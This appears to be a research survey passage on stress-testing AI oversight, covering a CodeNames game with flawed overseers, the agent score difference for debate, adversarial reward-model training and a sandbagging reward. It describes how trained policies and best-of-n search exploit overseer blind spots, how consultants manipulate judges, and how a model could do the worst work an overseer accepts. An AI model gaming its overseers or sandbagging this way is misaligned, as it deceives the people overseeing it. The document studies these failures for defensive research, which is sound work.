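The overseers were short programs that compared words by similarity to the clue. A flawless overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are closer still. The researchers then built in three flaws:

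- The **lazy** overseer skips two of the six good words. If it skips *ship*, it scores the clue 1 and underestimates it.
- The **negligent** overseer skips two of the four bad words. If it skips *beach*, it takes *spoon* for the closest bad word and scores the clue 4.
- The **biased** overseer looks at every word but halves the similarity of two bad words. If *beach* is one of them, it drops down the ranking and the clue again scores 4.

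In the *base* protocol, the overseer scores the clue unaided. In *consultancy*, the policy also lists the good words it is aiming at, and the overseer decides whether the guesser will reach all of them. In the *critiques* protocol, a second model, trained alongside the policy, makes three objections of the form "this bad word will come before that target." The overseer rejects the list if at least one objection is right.

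| Overseer's flaw | Base | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Negligent | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Biased | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Consultancy compensates for laziness because the overseer checks only the listed targets instead of all the good words. It still has to check all the bad words, though. If the policy lists *wave*, *ship* and *whale*, a negligent overseer that skips the bad word *beach* will accept the list. A critic can point out that *beach* comes before *whale*, so the overseer has to compare only those two words. The biased overseer gets that comparison wrong and dismisses the valid objection.

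The researchers conclude from this that, in general, AI assistance can take over the work of finding things to check, but the overseer still makes the final judgment. In their example of a person assessing a draft law, assistants could read the text and predict the law's effects, while the person would decide whether those effects meet its goals. Having several people judge might help, but only if their biases differ.

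The coverage follows from how the overseers were programmed, so it isn't an experimental finding. A negligent overseer with critiques behaves exactly like a flawless one with critiques, and the researchers confirmed that the training runs were identical. The experiment could show how well the critic would learn its task and how much damage the flaws that weren't covered would do.

### What the incentive changed

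The researchers tested the trained policies on 4,096 random games. Each entry below gives the score without the incentive, then with it at a strength of 0.75. In the last column, a search that picks the best of eight random clues replaces the trained policy.

| Protocol and overseer | True score, trained policy | Overseer's score, trained policy | True score, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, flawless | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.09 → 3.09 |
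| Base, lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 2.40 → 2.30 | 2.85 → 1.58 |
| Base, negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 4.22 → 4.00 | 2.16 → 1.12 |
| Base, biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 4.26 → 3.94 | 2.24 → 1.16 |
| Consultancy, negligent | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.10 → 2.04 | 2.16 → 1.09 |
| Consultancy, biased | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.14 → 2.12 | 2.20 → 1.13 |
| Critiques, negligent | 2.95 → 2.87 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 3.07 → 3.07 |
| Critiques, biased | 2.60 → 2.40 | 1.90 → 2.12 | 2.25 → 1.16 |

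With the negligent overseer and no assistance, the incentive cut the true score by 38% but the overseer's score by only 5%, so someone watching the overseer's score would hardly have noticed. The incentive worsened an existing problem rather than revealing a hidden one. Even without it, the flaw lowered the policy's true score to 2.78, from the 3.29 it reached with a flawless overseer, while the overseer rated it 4.22.

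A milder flaw is closer to the case the method is meant for. When the negligent overseer skipped only one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's score by about 0.05. In consultancy, which was harder to exploit, the milder flaw had no visible effect. Even with the full flaw and an incentive of 0.75, the true score in consultancy fell by only about 0.3.

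The lazy overseer shows that a lower true score doesn't always mean the overseer has been fooled. This overseer can only underestimate a clue, so under the incentive the model loses reward for good work the overseer missed. The model responded by giving worse clues, and the share of the overseer's verdicts that were correct rose from 49% to 66%. The researchers count an experiment as a failure only when the model is much worse than the overseer judges it to be.

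With critiques and a negligent overseer, the true score barely moved, from 2.95 to 2.87. The overseer was right 91% of the time in both cases, but its acceptance of a list was poor evidence that the list was correct. The policy had learned to list either all six good words or none, and the overseer's score under this protocol is the number of listed targets if it accepts them and zero otherwise. Its average of 0.78 therefore means that it accepted a six-word list for about 13% of clues, while the flawless reference's average of 0.24 corresponds to about 4%. If the policy kept strictly to all or none, roughly two thirds of the lists that the overseer accepted were wrong. Three objections were often too few for the critic to find the one that mattered.

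The game also leaves out the hardest case for the critic's protocol, a compelling objection to a correct answer. A critic can make such an objection in ordinary debate. But a commenter on the post pointed out that an objection in this game can never be too persuasive, because the strongest possible one names the same bad word that determines the true score. One of the researchers replied that a biased overseer might cover this case if it overrated how similar a bad word is to the clue, but the biased overseer they tested only underrated bad words. The incentive also applied only to the policy, not to the critic, so the experiment could not have produced a critic like the one in Wells and colleagues' study, which learned to attack correct solutions.

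### Trained policies and best-of-n search

The search was much more sensitive to the incentive than the trained policy was. It sampled clues at random, found the targets and critiques that would maximize the reward for each, and kept the clue with the highest reward. The researchers suggest that the search could exploit noise in the guesser's similarity scores, which would be hard for a trained policy to learn.

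The two methods' results differ most for consultancy. With a negligent overseer, the policy trained under the incentive scored 2.35 with consultancy and 1.73 without it, so consultancy seems to help. Under search, the scores were 1.09 with consultancy and 1.12 without it, so it offered no protection. The overseer ignores the same bad words in both protocols, so the policy could have found the same errors in both. Consultancy may have made them harder to learn, and the policy might have found more of them in a longer run. The researchers say that their runs did not seem to have fully converged, and that longer ones might have shown larger effects in the assisted protocols. An incentivized run can therefore miss errors too, and a search that takes little compute is a useful check alongside it.

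A flaw in a program is also much more consistent than a flaw in a person. The negligent overseer never looks at certain words, while a tired human reviewer misses different things on different days and may become suspicious after being fooled. The policy was small, and each result comes from a single training run, so the drop from 2.95 to 2.87 could be chance. The overseer's score rose slightly under the incentive with critiques, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

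### Agent score difference

Researchers can also test an oversight protocol by working out which behaviour it would reward, without training a model against it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose using this test instead of judge accuracy. They illustrate the problem with judge accuracy using a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

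Their measure is the *agent score difference*, or ASD:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a model has argued for that one in a separate run. The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, and a model scores higher by being honest. OpenTrust has an ASD of zero because the judge believes the true and false answers equally.

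The exponential formula for the optimal policy shows how such a difference would affect training. If the model starts out equally likely to argue for either answer and its reward is log p, its odds of arguing for the truth become (0.8/0.6)^(1/β). It argues for the truth 57% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 0.1. Swapping the two probabilities would make it argue for the false answer 95% of the time at β = 0.1, so under strong optimization the sign of the ASD matters more than its size. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the same exponential form to model which answer an agent would choose.

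They tested several protocols on 100 maths questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The models arguing were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. Here they used a version of the ASD based on squared errors, which avoids infinite logarithms. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), so it runs from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
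| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no opponent | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge's side (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest, but its lead over the judge alone was small, equivalent to less than 0.1 in probability. The judge could evidently tell many right answers from wrong ones unaided. Consultancy did far worse than a single unopposed argument, although the judge's side could ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the questioning made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants, unlike the other models, were told that it did not matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, so the questions may not be the whole explanation. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier work in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed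 with them more often.

Debate had a higher ASD when the debating models were better at persuading the judge, while consultancy showed no clear trend. Because the comparison covered only five kinds of agent, it only weakly supports the hope that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve.

The ASD takes little compute to measure because the experimenters don't train the model. They prompt it to argue honestly, prompt it to argue for a falsehood, and compare the rewards. A training run would show which behaviour the model ends up with. The measurement assumes that a prompted lie is about as convincing as a lie the model would learn to tell. If training found better lies, p_false would rise and the ASD would fall. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying earns more reward than honesty, and training could teach the model to lie on those. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues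 suggest looking at the worst cases for this reason.

### Errors that ordinary training might not find

An obvious objection to incentivized reward hacking is that the policy learns from the reference score which approved outputs are bad, information it wouldn't get in ordinary training. Without that score, the policy has no incentive to prefer a bad clue to a good one that the overseer rates equally. *Steering RL Training* makes a related case for studying reward hacking that emerges without direct encouragement, since this is how it often arises in practice.

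*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers trained a policy with an incentive to score highly with one reward model and poorly with a second, which stood in for a trusted reference. In a test with a gold model, this policy got the first reward model to prefer a worse answer on every test prompt. A policy trained in the ordinary way, for three times as many steps as gave the best results, did so on only about 8% of prompts. Many of its answers were still good, apart from quirks such as too much formatting. On three leading reward models, with people as the judges, the rates were 79 to 100% with the incentive and 18 to 24% without it. Training with the incentive therefore exposed many errors that prolonged ordinary training had not.

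But those errors also mattered for ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversarial answers to the reward model's training data, labelled as the worse answer in each pair. Ordinary training against the new reward model kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps as before. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a static test would barely have shown the change. The longer improvement doesn't prove that the policy would have found those errors, because the new examples may have taught the reward model to mark down strange text in general. The method also misses any error that the two reward models share.

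Ordinary training can find serious errors without an incentive to fool the overseer, as it did in every single-policy setup in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The incentive is therefore best used to find weaknesses, not to estimate how likely they are to appear. Once it has exposed an error, researchers can check how often the ordinary starting policy makes the same error, as in Lyu and colleagues' exposure score. They can also compare protocols by how strong an incentive each one withstands.

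The objection has less force if the developers' worry is a model that already wants to do badly. Such a model would supply its own incentive, and might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The commenter on the CodeNames post proposed a reward for this case:

−R_reference + λ × min(0, R_overseer − threshold).

Under this incentive, the model aims for the lowest reference score it can get, and receives a penalty, weighted by λ, only if the overseer's score falls below the threshold. This rewards the model for doing the worst work the overseer will accept, whereas the original incentive still rewards it for impressing the overseer. One of the researchers replied that catching a sandbagging model would seem to require an example of the same model doing better.
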